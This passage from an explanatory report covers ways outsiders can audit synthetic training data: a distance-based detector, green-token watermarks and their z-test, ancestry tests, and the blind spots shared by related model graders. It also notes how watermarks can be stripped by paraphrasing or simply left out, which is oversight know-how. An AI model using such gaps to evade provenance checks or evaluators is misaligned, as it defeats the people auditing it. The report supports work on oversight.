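If a corpus comes without records, an outsider can test the text itself. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a corpus: the variety of its vocabulary, how often rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They expect all three to be lower in synthetic text. If f is the list of the three measurements, μ their average in text known to be human-written and Σ a matrix of how they normally vary together, the score is

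s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

The score measures how far a document is from typical human writing, adjusted for normal variation. The researchers then compared human documents with documents from four generators. A randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one between 81 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 50 percent by chance. But each comparison used only 12 generated and 12 human documents, and no generator had more than 135 million parameters.

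They also tested how often the method wrongly flags clean text, aiming for 5 percent. With a simple way of setting the threshold, it flagged 21 percent of the encyclopaedic, legal and medical samples. A better way of setting it brought the rate to between 4 and 7 percent in all six subject areas. However, most of the clean samples came from templates, so the error rate on real contracts or medical notes is unknown.

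Computing time is another obstacle. On an ordinary processor, the full test took 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, screening Olmo 3's pretraining text would take at least 20 million hours. Myakala and colleagues regard these times as an upper bound, since specialised chips would be much faster.

Even with a perfect detector of synthetic text, an outsider could tell only that a model wrote a passage, not which model wrote it or whether the opinions in it came from that model or from a human-written seed. Using the detector would also require access to the training corpus, which the leading laboratories don't release.

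### Watermarks and ancestry tests

A watermark can identify the generator, sometimes without access to the corpus. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part before each token, and the generator slightly favours green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If the two parts are equally large and G of N tokens are green, the test is

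z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

Unmarked text gives a z near zero. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the same green tokens. If 52 percent of its tokens are green, z is about 1.3 in a sample of 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 tokens it is 4, which chance would produce only about three times in 100,000. A tester can keep generating text from the student, so even a faint trace may be enough to detect. In 2024, Sander and colleagues detected a watermark in student models with high confidence when only 5 percent of the training text carried it.

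The watermark test works only if the generator's developer watermarked its output and either shares the key or runs the test. Anyone who runs an open model on their own chips can leave the watermark out, and most documented synthetic datasets came from open models. Pan and colleagues also found in 2025 that paraphrasing watermarked text before training could remove the trace from the student model.

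Ancestry tests look for similarities between finished models to tell whether one was derived from another. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers with those of its suspected parent and of unrelated models. Their test detected 80 to 90 percent of the models that developers had fine-tuned from another model, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it flagged were real. But these models shared parameters with their parents. A model trained from scratch on pages that Qwen3 rewrote shares no parameters with Qwen3, so the test could miss Qwen3's influence.

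Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied the harder problem of identifying which model wrote a student model's training text. Given a list of candidates, they found that shared wording was unreliable evidence, but that students copied their generators' grammatical patterns. The method works only if the right generator is on the list, and it would probably work less well for a model that learned from many generators, some of which had learned from one another. A match also doesn't show which values the student took on.

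### When related models write the text and grade the result

An outsider could test how a model behaves without examining its history, but developers increasingly use models for the tests too. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees used the same or similar models to write training data, write test questions and score the answers. One judged generated data by the confidence of the model that generated it, while admitting that this was circular.

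Suppose a generator's default answer to the library question is "weigh both sides". It writes the student's training text, and a closely related model grades the student. The student's score goes up as its answers become more like the grader's. Self-preference in model judges makes this worse, but the problem would remain without it, because related models tend to overlook the same things.

A shared blind spot can greatly reduce the number of slanted answers a grader catches. If an unrelated grader catches 80 percent of them, a related grader that is blind to half of them and otherwise just as good catches only 40 percent. Synthetic test questions can hide even more slant, because a model can't score badly on a subject the generator never raises. For this reason, one expert Kapania and colleagues interviewed worried that synthetic tests give false confidence about how models treat minorities.

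Giving up model graders would also make oversight harder. One interviewee said that a cybersecurity expert could need 45 minutes to produce a single test sample, and another worked at a company where dozens of teams tested models every week. Kapania and colleagues warn that without synthetic data many evaluations might not happen. A safeguard that requires less human work is to use graders from unrelated model families and have people grade a random sample of the same answers, which would reveal shared blind spots. To choose an unrelated grader, an outside evaluator needs to know which models wrote the training text.

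### The case for inspectable synthetic text

A developer can avoid many of these problems by publishing its synthetic text with the prompts and seeds that produced it. Copyright makes this harder for human-written text. The Allen Institute for AI and others release web crawls at some legal risk, and Books3 went offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group. Text without a human author has no US copyright of its own, so a synthetic corpus is safer to release as long as it doesn't closely paraphrase protected pages. Pleias could publish SYNTH partly because most of its seeds came from Wikipedia.

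With the seeds, an outsider can measure what the generator changed. They could sample 1,000 pages that take a side on a contested question and count how many of the rewritten versions still take that side, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If half no longer did, the outsider could run the same prompt on the same pages with another generator to find out whether the prompt or the model was responsible. Ordinary web pages don't allow this comparison because they have no earlier version to compare against.

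Access to the whole pipeline can help people trace problems in synthetic data. One practitioner interviewed by Kapania and colleagues wanted test prompts that reflected different social identities, but found that "all the responses were about tacos". The team traced this to one example about Mexican food that a fault had inserted into the instructions, a cause they could not have identified from the responses alone.

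Publishing only the prompts would not be enough. Another interviewee was sure that no competitor could recreate their company's dataset even with exact instructions. Outsiders therefore also need the generated text, which at hundreds of billions of tokens is too long to read. They can search for slants they already suspect, but subliminal learning could pass on traits that no search would find.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep this material private. The same interviewee saw synthetic data as an easy way for a company to distinguish its model when every developer starts from the same web pages. A developer who agreed would want to keep its prompts and generated text secret even if no copyright owner could object to their release.
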